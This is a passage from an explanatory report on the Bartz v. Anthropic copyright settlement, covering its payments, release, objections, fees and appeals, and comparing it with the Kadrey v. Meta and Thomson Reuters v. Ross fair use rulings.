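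After Alsup retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín had to decide whether to give the settlement final approval. The authors' lawyers knew of some objections that they had not filed with the court, and in April Martínez-Olguín (2026) ordered them to put those on the public docket within two days. She heard the motion on 14 May but delayed her ruling to understand the objections better, according to an Ars Technica report that Currier (2026) reposted. She approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

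### What Anthropic has to pay and destroy

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments. The total comes to about $3,109 for each of the 482,460 listed books, before costs. The calendar dates for the first, third and fourth instalments come from AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

| Amount | Deadline |
|---|---|
| $300 million | 2 October 2025, five business days after preliminary approval |
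| $300 million | 27 July 2026, five business days after final approval |
| $450 million | 25 September 2026 |
| $450 million | 25 September 2027 |

Anthropic also owes interest on the two larger instalments, and a big enough fundraising or stock market listing could make either one due sooner. Anthropic cannot get unclaimed money back, and if some owners don't claim, the others receive more.

Anthropic also had to destroy the original LibGen and PiLiMi files, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It may keep files that the law requires it to preserve, which could include evidence for other lawsuits. It may also keep its scans of print books and any copies made from them. The agreement does not require it to destroy its Books3 files.

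One objector asked the court to make Anthropic delete its AI models too. Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She did not discuss whether a model trained on a LibGen file might contain a copy that "originates" from that file, although Alsup had assumed in 2025 that Anthropic's models contained copies of their training books.

### What the owners gave up

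The settlement's release, the part in which people give up their claims, covers Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including their use to train and develop models.

The release is much broader than the claim Alsup had certified for the class, which concerned only the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. He had already ruled that the scanning and the training were fair use, but that ruling did not bind owners other than the named plaintiffs. Those other owners could have asked another judge to disagree, but those who stayed in the settlement gave up the chance to do so over past copying.

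They also gave up claims over "uploading and seeding", meaning any pieces of their books that Anthropic's computers sent to other people while torrenting. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson could have made a separate claim for this under the right to distribute copies, but they had relied only on the reproduction right.

Faisal (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the settlement pays for the piracy and not for the training. That fairly explains why Anthropic paid so much, since the threat of enormous damages came from the downloads. But the same payment also protects Anthropic from claims over past training on every listed book.

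The release has several limits:

- It ends at 25 August 2025, so owners can still sue over anything Anthropic did later.
- It does not cover output claims, whatever their date.
- It covers only books on the Works List.
- It protects Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff, but not other companies that copied the same books.

The settlement also gives Anthropic no licence for future training, as Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) stressed.

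Anthropic downloaded Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* from all three pirate libraries and later scanned it. Under the settlement, the novel's owners could still sue if Claude had recited a chapter to a user in 2024, or if Anthropic copied the novel into a new training set in 2027. They could not sue over a training copy made in 2023. They also seem to have given up any claim over the Books3 file, even though Alsup left Books3 out of the class, because the release applies to everything Anthropic did with a listed book, not only to the LibGen and PiLiMi copies.

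The right to sue over future training may be worth little. Anthropic still has its scan of the novel and would surely rely on the fair use reasoning that Alsup accepted in June 2025. The settlement also ended the three authors' chance to get an appeals court to reject that reasoning, because the final judgment permanently dismissed their whole case.

Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, called the 2025 ruling a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Her statement goes too far, because one trial judge's ruling against three authors does not settle the law for everyone else.

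### Did the pirated books train Claude?

In the agreement, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. Yet the Associated Press described the books as "used to train the Claude chatbot" in the full headline of *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of both collections, but he did not find that it had released any of those models to customers. AI companies train many models only for research and testing, so his finding does not confirm the headline, and Anthropic's statement and his finding can both be true.

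The statement is narrow. It does not mention Books3, the third pirated collection. Anthropic had admitted using The Pile, a dataset that included Books3, so the statement does not rule out pirated books in Claude's training data. It would not cover an experiment in which engineers trained an unreleased model on LibGen books and used the results to choose training data for a released one. It also does not cover Anthropic's use of LibGen books in the filter that checks Claude's answers for copied text, because that isn't training.

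No court tested the statement. Martínez-Olguín quoted it when she answered objectors who wanted more than money, but she made no finding on it. There is still some reason to believe it, because Anthropic made it in a binding contract after the authors' lawyers had received tens of thousands of the company's documents and questioned its staff. On this evidence, Anthropic trained some models on books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but nobody has shown that those models included a version of Claude that the public could use.

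The settlement pays the same share for every listed book, regardless of whether or how much Anthropic used it to train models.

### Who claimed the money

Owners had to submit a claim form by 30 March 2026, a week later than the date in an Anthropic Copyright Settlement notice to class members. By 16 April they had claimed 440,490 books, 91.3 per cent of the list, according to the July 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

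That rate is high for a class action. Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of eligible people take part in the average class action settlement. The administrator sent notices by post and email to 594,945 potential class members, using contact details from writers' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and other sources. Notices that were not returned as undeliverable went to potential copyright owners of 99.5 per cent of the listed books.

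Publishers also helped to raise the claim rate, because one company could claim thousands of titles. Bloomsbury alone had 14,087 titles on the list, nearly 3 per cent of the total. A co-owner named on another owner's valid claim form could be paid without filing one herself.

The 91.3 per cent is therefore a share of books, not of people. Sridhar was wrong to say that more than 91 per cent of the "authors and publishers covered by the settlement" had claimed. The share of authors who filed a form could have been much lower.

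Some accounts put the number of claimants at nearly 120,000. Martínez-Olguín's order gives no count, so it does not confirm that number or show whether it refers to people, companies or forms. Dividing it by the 506,194 potential class members whose notices did not come back would not give a reliable participation rate, because many of those people may not have owned any rights and a single claimant could represent thousands of books.

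Few copyright owners opted out of the settlement. The administrator received 350 valid, timely opt-out requests covering 1,802 books, and some of those who opted out have since sued Anthropic themselves.

### The objections

Martínez-Olguín counted 54 objections and comments, some of them from people outside the class, who had no legal standing to object. She overruled all the objections. At the May hearing she gave each objector only a couple of minutes, but her written order dealt with the objections more fully, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026).

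Many objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little. It came to about $3,100 a book, or 2 per cent of the $150,000 that a jury could have awarded for wilful infringement. Martínez-Olguín answered that the objectors had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. The class might have lost and received nothing. Even a win could have meant years of appeals. A verdict of many billions might also have been reduced or overturned, because courts have questioned whether huge totals of statutory damages violate a defendant's right to due process.

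Her answer is a persuasive defence of the settlement as a whole. The payment is about four times the $750 that courts most often award in copyright cases, and far more than most authors would have earned from selling Anthropic one copy. But it compensates them for past copying and does nothing about competition from AI. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reported that some authors thought the payment was small compared with what they saw as a big, continuing threat.

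Other objectors wanted the court to add books to the list. Martínez-Olguín refused, because the owners of unlisted books had kept their right to sue.

Other people objected to the treatment of group registrations, in which an owner registers several works together. The authors' lawyers had counted books by copyright registration number, so an owner with several books under one number might expect several payments but find only one entry. Martínez-Olguín gave these objectors a less satisfying answer. She treated the objection as another request to add books to the list and did not examine the counting method separately.

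Several people wanted Anthropic to change its practices by adopting licensing schemes, crediting sources in Claude's answers or ending training on scanned books. The judge said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. Another objector complained that Anthropic was getting a release only for its past conduct. Martínez-Olguín pointed out that this helped the class, since owners kept the right to sue over Anthropic's future conduct.

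Some objectors also complained that the notices steered owners towards filing a claim and did not explain what their rights might be worth. The judge replied that the notice gave the full range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000, and explained how to opt out. She and Alsup had scrutinised the wording more closely than judges often do, and the court had issued several orders about it.

### The lawyers' fees

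The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million, or 20 per cent of the fund, and later reduced their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101,561,111, about 6.8 per cent of the fund.

The judge based the lawyers' fee on their work rather than on the size of the fund. They reported 22,490.6 hours and expected to spend another 11,891 on the case. At their usual rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour, the combined hours were worth about $27.1 million. She multiplied that by 3.75 to reward them for the result and for the risk that they would never be paid. The $187.5 million they wanted would have required a multiplier of 6.92, which she thought would give them a windfall.

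The award still pays the lawyers about $2,950 an hour, including hours they had not yet worked. That is generous, but they would have received nothing if they had lost. The judge also held back a tenth of the fee until they account for how the money was distributed, and she can reduce it if they work fewer hours than they predicted.

The cut from $187.5 million was worth about $195 for each claimed book. Martínez-Olguín also reduced the awards to the three class representatives (Bartz's company, Johnson's company and Charles Graeber) from the requested $50,000 each to $15,000 each.

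### Appeals by two groups of lawyers and one objector

Owners and lawyers had until 19 August 2026 to appeal. Writer Beware reported three notices of appeal that month.

Lawyers who had represented publishers in the settlement talks filed the first appeal, challenging Martínez-Olguín's refusal to award fees to any firm that the court had not appointed to represent the class. The next day Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, a firm that had worked on behalf of authors, filed a similar appeal. Neither appeal threatened to delay payments to owners, because the agreement allows the administrator to pay them while an appeal solely about fees is pending.

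On 31 August, a class member whose objection Martínez-Olguín had overruled also appealed, challenging the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees. She filed her notice of appeal late and in the wrong form, but the court told her to file it again, and one writer following the case thought it might still be valid.

Her appeal risked delaying everyone's payment, because the agreement does not allow payments to owners until any appeal against the settlement itself is over. The administrator still planned to start paying in November, which suggests that her appeal had failed by then or that the two sides did not consider it valid.

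### What one book earned

About $122.5 million went to costs, including the lawyers' fees and expenses, the class representatives' awards and $18.2 million for running the settlement. That left nearly $1.378 billion for owners. Courtney Milan, a novelist who has followed the case closely, divided this by the 440,490 claimed books and got about $3,127 per book. Writer Beware reproduced her calculation.

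That is slightly more than the $3,109 a book that the fund provided before costs. The owners of nearly 42,000 listed books had not filed claims, and their shares would have come to about $130 million, enough to cover all the costs.

Before paying anyone, the administrator had to find out who owned each book. In early September it sent claimants a summary showing who else had claimed each title, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). If the claimants agreed on their shares, the book could go into the first round of payments. Disputed books had to wait, and a neutral lawyer, Theodore Cheng, would settle any dispute the claimants could not resolve.

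In October the two sides told the court that they expected to make the first payments in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the same week and put the first payment at about 70 per cent of the total for each book. That matches the first three instalments, which add up to $1.05 billion, exactly 70 per cent of the fund before interest.

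Faisal reported that the money had begun to arrive and that the first payment was $2,203.56 a book. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) gave about the same amount before the payments went out. The first source is a small technology site and the second is the blog of a company that sells writing software. The figure lacks official confirmation, since it does not appear on the settlement website's front page or in the July order.

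It is plausible, though, because seventy per cent of Milan's $3,127 is about $2,189, and interest on the fund could easily account for the other $14. Faisal also wrote that the first round covered nearly 450,000 books, more than owners had claimed by April. More books would mean a smaller share for each, but more than a year of interest could make up that difference too.

Suppose that *The Lost Night* was in the first round and that Bartz's company shares the payment equally with her publisher. Half each is the default for books other than educational ones, as long as the publisher still holds the rights. If the reported figure is right, the payments would be roughly as follows:

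| Payment for *The Lost Night* | Whole book | Author's half |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, as reported | $2,203.56 | $1,101.78 |
| Remaining 30 per cent, estimated | about $940 | about $470 |
| Total | about $3,140 | about $1,570 |

A writer who has published her own book, or whose rights have returned to her from a publisher, can keep the whole payment.

The equal split angered many authors. Bloomsbury could expect about $21 million before costs, or half of a $3,000 payment for each of its 14,087 titles. Some writers thought publishers had done little to earn this, and one complained that her publisher would take half the money for two of her books after failing to register three others. Publishers argue that many contracts already split any money recovered for infringement equally, so for those books the default only follows what the author had signed. Some rights holders chose to give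 up their share. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, said it would pass about $1.2 million on to the writers of roughly 400 books, according to Faisal.

### The last $450 million

Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the final instalment of $450 million. But if it raised at least $10 billion by selling shares to the public after making the third payment, it would have to pay the final instalment within 30 days of completing the sale.

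That seems to have happened. Faisal reported that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and Entangled Text put the offering at $81.3 billion, more than eight times the threshold. The 70 per cent payout indicates that Anthropic had already made the third payment. On those facts, the listing brought the deadline forward by about nine months, to around 19 December. The deadline could be a few days later, because the 30 days run from the completion of the share sale, which normally follows the first day of trading.

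The front page of the settlement website did not confirm the new deadline. In late November the site gave no date for paying owners the rest, except that it would come after Anthropic's final payment.

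## Other rulings on AI training: Kadrey v. Meta and Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The settlement ended *Bartz* before an appeals court could review Judge Alsup's reasoning, but other judges have considered many of the same questions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same San Francisco court ruled in a case about books that Meta had taken from pirate libraries. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that training AI on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Neither ruling contradicts Alsup's conclusion that training Claude was fair use, but each rejects part of his reasoning.

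### How Meta got its books

Meta makes a family of language models called Llama. Thirteen writers sued it in 2023, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. Judge Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books.

Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. But individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and only one publisher proposed a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to find out whether its books were worth training on. If they were, Meta planned to license them or similar works.

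The following spring, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on the LibGen files instead. It gave up on licensing once it confirmed that LibGen had most of the books certain publishers could have licensed to it. In early 2024 it also torrented Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries.

Unlike Anthropic, Meta lets people download and run its models, so it could not rely on a filter between the model and the user, which had counted in Anthropic's favour before Alsup. Meta instead gave Llama extra training to prevent it from reproducing books. Meta's expert then tried prompts designed to extract memorised text and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert could not extract more than that either. A company that releases its models can therefore still show that they don't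 output copies, as long as the protection is built into the model.

### Why Meta won

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. People read novels and memoirs for entertainment or education, whereas Llama's users ask it to edit emails, translate documents or write code.

Chhabria rejected the comparison between training and reading, though. A group of law professors had made it in support of the authors, to argue that Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria replied that a model learns by predicting a missing word, adjusting itself and repeating this billions or trillions of times, which is not how a person reads. He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta built a tool that anyone could use to produce new writing.

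He also refused to apply *Sega v. Accolade*, because Accolade had copied Sega's code only to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect. Llama, by contrast, learns from word order, word choice and syntax, which are how writers express themselves. He distinguished Google Books on similar grounds, because Google's search tool would work just as well on books full of gibberish, while a language model needs good writing.

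Chhabria considered the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the most important. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce text from their books and that Meta's copying deprived them of licence fees. He called both arguments "clear losers". Llama could reproduce only about fifty words of a book, too few to replace it, and he agreed with Alsup that authors have no right to the market for licensing a transformative use.

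He thought the authors could have won with a third argument, that AI might produce so many competing books that theirs would sell less. But they had not mentioned this in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta produced expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales, they answered with a few pages of an expert report about AI-generated books flooding Amazon.

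Chhabria said that this evidence did not show whether Llama could write such books, whether those books competed with a memoir by Sarah Silverman, or how many sales they had taken. It also did not compare Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but it offered evidence of no harm, and the authors offered only speculation in reply. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta.

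Andrea Bartz and her fellow plaintiffs argued that AI would flood the market with competing books, but Judge Alsup held that such competition did not count against fair use. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge thought the same argument could win the case, but Sarah Silverman and her fellow plaintiffs barely made the argument.

Chhabria stressed that his decision affected only the thirteen writers, because he had not certified a class. He wrote that it established only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to gather evidence for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful.

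### The market dilution theory

Chhabria called the harm he had in mind "market dilution". A model can dilute the market for a book without copying any of its sentences, by letting people produce large numbers of other books that readers buy instead. He thought this threatened the basic aim of copyright, which is to give people a reason to create.

The damage would vary from book to book. A reader who wants Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon B. Johnson will probably still buy it, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson could lose sales. AI would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales much, Chhabria wrote, but it might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He expected news articles and gardening guides to be more vulnerable than literary fiction, and typical romance and spy novels more vulnerable than classics.

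Courts had rarely needed to consider this kind of harm because most fair use cases involve one new work that resembles an old one, and a single similar novel takes few sales. A language model, however, can generate millions of works with very little human time or creativity.

Chhabria also made dilution harder to prove. He wrote that judges should compare the market with one in which companies trained language models without copyrighted books, not one in which the models don't exist. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies a year to 6,000 after AI romances appear. If a model trained only on out-of-copyright books would have reduced them to 7,000, the copying is responsible for 1,000 of the 4,000 lost sales. Chhabria expected the difference between training with and without copyrighted books to matter in most cases, because there was plenty of evidence that training on books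 makes models more creative and better at long pieces of text.

Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. He found it inaccurate and said it was no basis for "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis".

#### Objections to the theory

Meta and the law professors on its side argued that competition counts only when the competing text itself infringes copyright. Chhabria discussed law professor Matthew Sag's work and rejected it on this point. Sag's later *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative, collective harm, but accepts that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, states its objection in its subtitle, "Competition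 Is Not Infringement".

Sag's point about collective harm is serious. A model trained on 50,000 romance novels would write almost as well if the company had left out any one of them, so no novelist could show that she lost a sale because the company copied her book. But under the fourth factor, courts also consider what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did, so a judge can weigh the effect of copying all 50,000.

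Separating the harm caused by copied expression from the harm caused by ideas is harder. Readers may choose an AI romance for its grumpy duke and marriage of convenience, which nobody owns. A human novelist could use them to win over all of another writer's readers without owing her anything. Chhabria replied that a language model writes better because it trained on protected expression, whereas the products in the older software cases did not benefit from the creative expression their makers had copied. That is a good reason not to treat the two kinds of competition alike, but it doesn't establish how much of the lost income a judge should count.

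The theory fits the wording of section 107 better than Alsup's refusal to give competition any weight. But Chhabria did not need it to decide the case, so his remarks about it are not binding and do not explain why Meta won. They are best read as advice on what evidence authors should collect for future lawsuits.

Judge Chhabria said in Kadrey that authors have no right to the market for training licences, and also that AI companies will generally have to pay for them. These statements are consistent because a lost licence fee can't by itself make copying unfair, but if market dilution makes it unfair, the company needs permission and the author can charge for it.

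Chhabria therefore called the idea that such rulings would stop AI development "ridiculous". Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. He thought that if books were as valuable for training as Meta said, the company would find a way to pay for them. He also said that training for a nonprofit purpose, such as medical research, might be fair use despite some market dilution.

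### How the two judges treated pirated downloads

Both judges said that downloading a book is a different use from training on it. They disagreed about the purpose of the download.

Alsup concluded from what Anthropic had done with the files that it was building a permanent library. Chhabria held that a court must consider Meta's downloads in light of their "ultimate, highly transformative purpose" of training Llama, and that the downloads were transformative because the training was. He cited the Google Books decision in support and noted that Alsup had ruled otherwise.

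The files Anthropic never trained on had counted heavily against it. The writers suing Meta said that it, too, had downloaded copies it never used, but Chhabria found no evidence of that. Two Meta employees swore that, as far as they knew, Meta had used every download for training or for related work such as testing. Chhabria considered the first LibGen download, which Meta made to test the books, a reasonable first step towards training. He added that even if some copies had gone unused, fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible.

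The judges also disagreed about whether it mattered that the copies were pirated. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought. Chhabria wrote that calling a download piracy "begs the question", because a fair use case is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He thought, for example, that a researcher who downloads books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries would almost certainly be protected by fair use. He admitted that such a researcher would have fewer other ways of getting the books than Meta had. This concession is important because Alsup's broader view applied only to books that a company could have obtained lawfully.

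Under the fourth factor, Alsup found that each copy Anthropic downloaded had displaced a sale. Chhabria thought losing "isolated sales to AI developers" could not outweigh such a transformative purpose.

The harm from downloading books without paying depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the conduct. Chhabria was thinking of downloading by AI companies alone, in which case an author might lose a few dozen sales of each title. Alsup was thinking of a rule that let anyone planning a fair use do the same, and textbook publishers could then lose most of their customers.

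Chhabria still treated the source as relevant. Meta's downloads would count against it if they had helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue or making it easier for other people to get free books. The authors' lawyer had suggested that Meta's example would make pirate libraries seem more respectable, but conceded there was no evidence of this. But one of Meta's own experts testified that, depending on its settings, the company had more likely than not added to the torrent network's bandwidth and storage.

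The rulings differ partly because Anthropic kept millions of files after it stopped training on them, and there was no similar evidence about Meta. Chhabria might well have ruled against Anthropic on those files. But he would probably have excused the original downloads, which the class was suing over, if he believed Anthropic had made them for training. If *Bartz* had gone to trial, Anthropic could have used his order to argue that Alsup had applied the wrong test.

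#### Did Meta upload books too?

Torrenting software may upload pieces of a file during the download, which the parties called leeching, and afterward, which they called seeding. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding but apparently did nothing about leeching.

The authors therefore added a claim that Meta had distributed their books. They said Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it downloaded, and that it had left leeching on because turning it off would have slowed its downloads. Meta answered that even if it had uploaded something, this did not show it had uploaded any of these authors' books.

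Meta's win on training does not settle this claim, which involves the separate right to distribute copies. Sending a piece of a novel to a stranger does not help train Llama. Meta could argue that the uploads were just a by-product of downloading for a lawful purpose, but that argument would be difficult to make if, as some testimony suggested, it could have changed the settings.

Neither side had asked for summary judgment on the uploads, so Chhabria's June 2025 order left that claim undecided. He scheduled a conference for 11 July 2025 to discuss how the claim should proceed.

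### Ross and the Westlaw headnotes

Thomson Reuters v. Ross concerned legal summaries rather than books. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

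Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross then paid another company, LegalEase, for training material. LegalEase supplied about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Its writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to that headnote, so Ross got the judgements of Westlaw's editors about relevance as well as their words.

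Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The case continued without it.

#### The trial court changes its mind

Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide whether the copying was fair. While preparing for the trial, he studied the case more closely and concluded that he had been wrong. In February 2025 he decided the question himself, in favor of Thomson Reuters.

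He had compared 2,830 headnotes, one at a time, with the matching questions and court opinions. For 2,243 of them, he thought the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. The real headnotes were under seal, so he made one up as an example. It began, "Originality, for copyright purposes, means that the work was independently created", and the matching question was whether that was so.

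On fair use, Bibas decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross. He found that Ross's use of the headnotes to build a commercial competitor to Westlaw was not transformative. Ross relied on *Sega* and similar cases, pointing out that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it had turned into numerical data to train its software. Bibas replied that those cases were about computer code, and that competitors had needed to copy it to innovate. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions.

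Bibas also counted harm to a possible market in data for training legal AI, which conflicts with both California rulings. He wrote that Ross had not proved that no such market existed or that its copying would not affect one. He differed from the California judges partly because he had already found Ross's use not transformative, so Ross could not rely on the rule that copyright owners cannot claim the market for a transformative use.

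He limited the ruling with a note to readers that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

#### The Third Circuit agrees

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, heard Ross's appeal in June 2026. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. On 29 September, the court upheld Bibas's decision. This was the first US appeals ruling on whether training AI can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

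Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross's system was "not a generative AI, meaning it would not create any new expression". It only returned passages that judges had already written.

The court accepted that using headnotes for training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But Ross's use was minimally transformative at best, because Westlaw used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that did the same.

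According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court distinguished Google Books because Google's search tool could lead readers to buy the scanned books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The software cases did not help Ross either, because it did not need the headnotes. It could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote.

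Bibas had decided the third fair use factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour because its customers never saw a headnote. The appeals court, however, held that Ross had taken more than it needed and that each headnote was a complete work. Ross's argument that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes did not persuade the court.

The court also noted that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the rules, and that one employee had used a student account while hiding who he worked for. The court said this behaviour counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith matters.

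Reactions were divided. In the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argued for reading the decision broadly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use and said the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to words when there are very few ways to express an idea.

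### What the Ross decision means for Alsup's reasoning

The decision does little to weaken Alsup's conclusion that training Claude was fair use, because the appeals court emphasised the same facts he had used to distinguish Ross's tool from Claude. Anthropic can also argue that Claude is a general assistant and not a replacement for novels.

That answer is weaker for a specialised product. A company that trained a model on romance novels and sold it as a tool for writing them would be much closer to Ross. Chhabria similarly wrote that training a model designed to produce competing works might be less transformative than training one for general use.

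Alsup's view of what Anthropic needed is easier to challenge, because he excused the copying even though the company could have paid writers to produce training text. A judge following the Third Circuit might answer that saving money is another form of convenience. Anthropic could reply that nobody can commission millions of books, whereas Ross could have written 25,000 questions. That seems right for the whole collection but less convincing for any particular novel.

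These rulings have weakened Anthropic's argument from *Sega* the most. Judges Chhabria and Bibas, and now an appeals court, have all refused to extend that line of cases to training on written text.

The decision supports both sides on the pirated library. The court's remark about ease is consistent with Alsup's refusal to accept cost and convenience as excuses for the downloads. But the judges also looked past the training step to the purpose of the finished product, which they found unfair. An AI company could argue from this that a court should judge its downloads by the fair purpose they eventually served. Anthropic had wanted Alsup to take a similar approach, and Chhabria took it for Meta.

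None of this binds judges in California, because a federal appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own region, and California is in the Ninth Circuit. Alsup and Chhabria do not bind each other or their colleagues either, since one trial judge's decision is at most persuasive to another. Lawyers still expect the Third Circuit's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

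### The Copyright Office's view

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* in May 2025, about six weeks before the two California rulings. In it, the Office took positions on pirated sources and market dilution.

The report's position on pirated sources is between Alsup's and Chhabria's. The Office thought that knowingly using a pirated dataset should count against fair use but not decide the question on its own. This is more practical than Alsup's broader view because it leaves room for the four factors. It also gives the source more weight than Chhabria did, since he wanted evidence that Meta had helped the pirates.

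The Office accepted the dilution theory, though it acknowledged that no court had yet explored it. It reasoned that section 107 refers to any effect on the market, and that AI can produce text at a speed and scale that threaten sales of similar human work. Like Chhabria, it gave romance novels as an example.

The Office disagreed with both California judges about licence fees. Where companies can buy training licences, or a market for them is likely to be feasible, it thought the lost fees should count against fair use. It was also not persuaded by comparisons between training and human learning, since a student who wants to learn from a library's books still can't copy all of them.

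The report does not bind judges, and another part of the federal government disagrees with it. Masnick (2026) reported in September, in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, that the Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defence in the New York Times's lawsuit against it. Before it lost, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

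### The next judge to consider pirated sources

Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, may be the next to rule on pirated training data. In late October 2026, he was considering, in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, whether training on books and news articles was fair use (Sag, 2026, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*).

The briefs before him take up the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. Sag says getting training material from "unsavory sources" is not a separate use and matters only under the fourth factor. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, says knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on either California ruling.

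| Court and case | Source of copies | Use | Market harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco federal court, *Bartz*, June 2025 | Pirated and purchased books | Training Claude | Assumed competing books, but gave them no weight | Fair use |
| Same case | Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi | Permanent library | Lost sales | Fair use defence rejected on summary judgment |
| San Francisco federal court, *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Books3, LibGen and Anna's Archive | Downloading books and training Llama | Dilution could count, but the authors lacked evidence | Fair use against 13 authors; upload claim undecided |
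| Delaware federal court, *Ross*, February 2025 | Westlaw headnotes | Training a rival search tool | Substitute for Westlaw; harm to a possible market in training data | Not fair use |
| Third Circuit, *Ross*, September 2026 | Westlaw headnotes | Training a rival search tool | Substitute for Westlaw | Not fair use |

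## Lawsuits outside the settlement

Authors and music publishers are still suing Anthropic over the downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi that led to the $1.5 billion settlement. Most of them want a judge to agree with Alsup that downloading a book needs its own justification, whatever the company later did with the file. By early December 2026, no judge in these lawsuits had ruled on that question.

### Who can still sue

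The settlement ended claims over past copying of the books on the Works List, except for owners who opted out. Four kinds of claim remain:

- Owners who opted out by 9 February 2026 can sue over all of Anthropic's copying. The journalist John Carreyrou, who wrote *Bad Blood*, about the Theranos fraud, is doing so.
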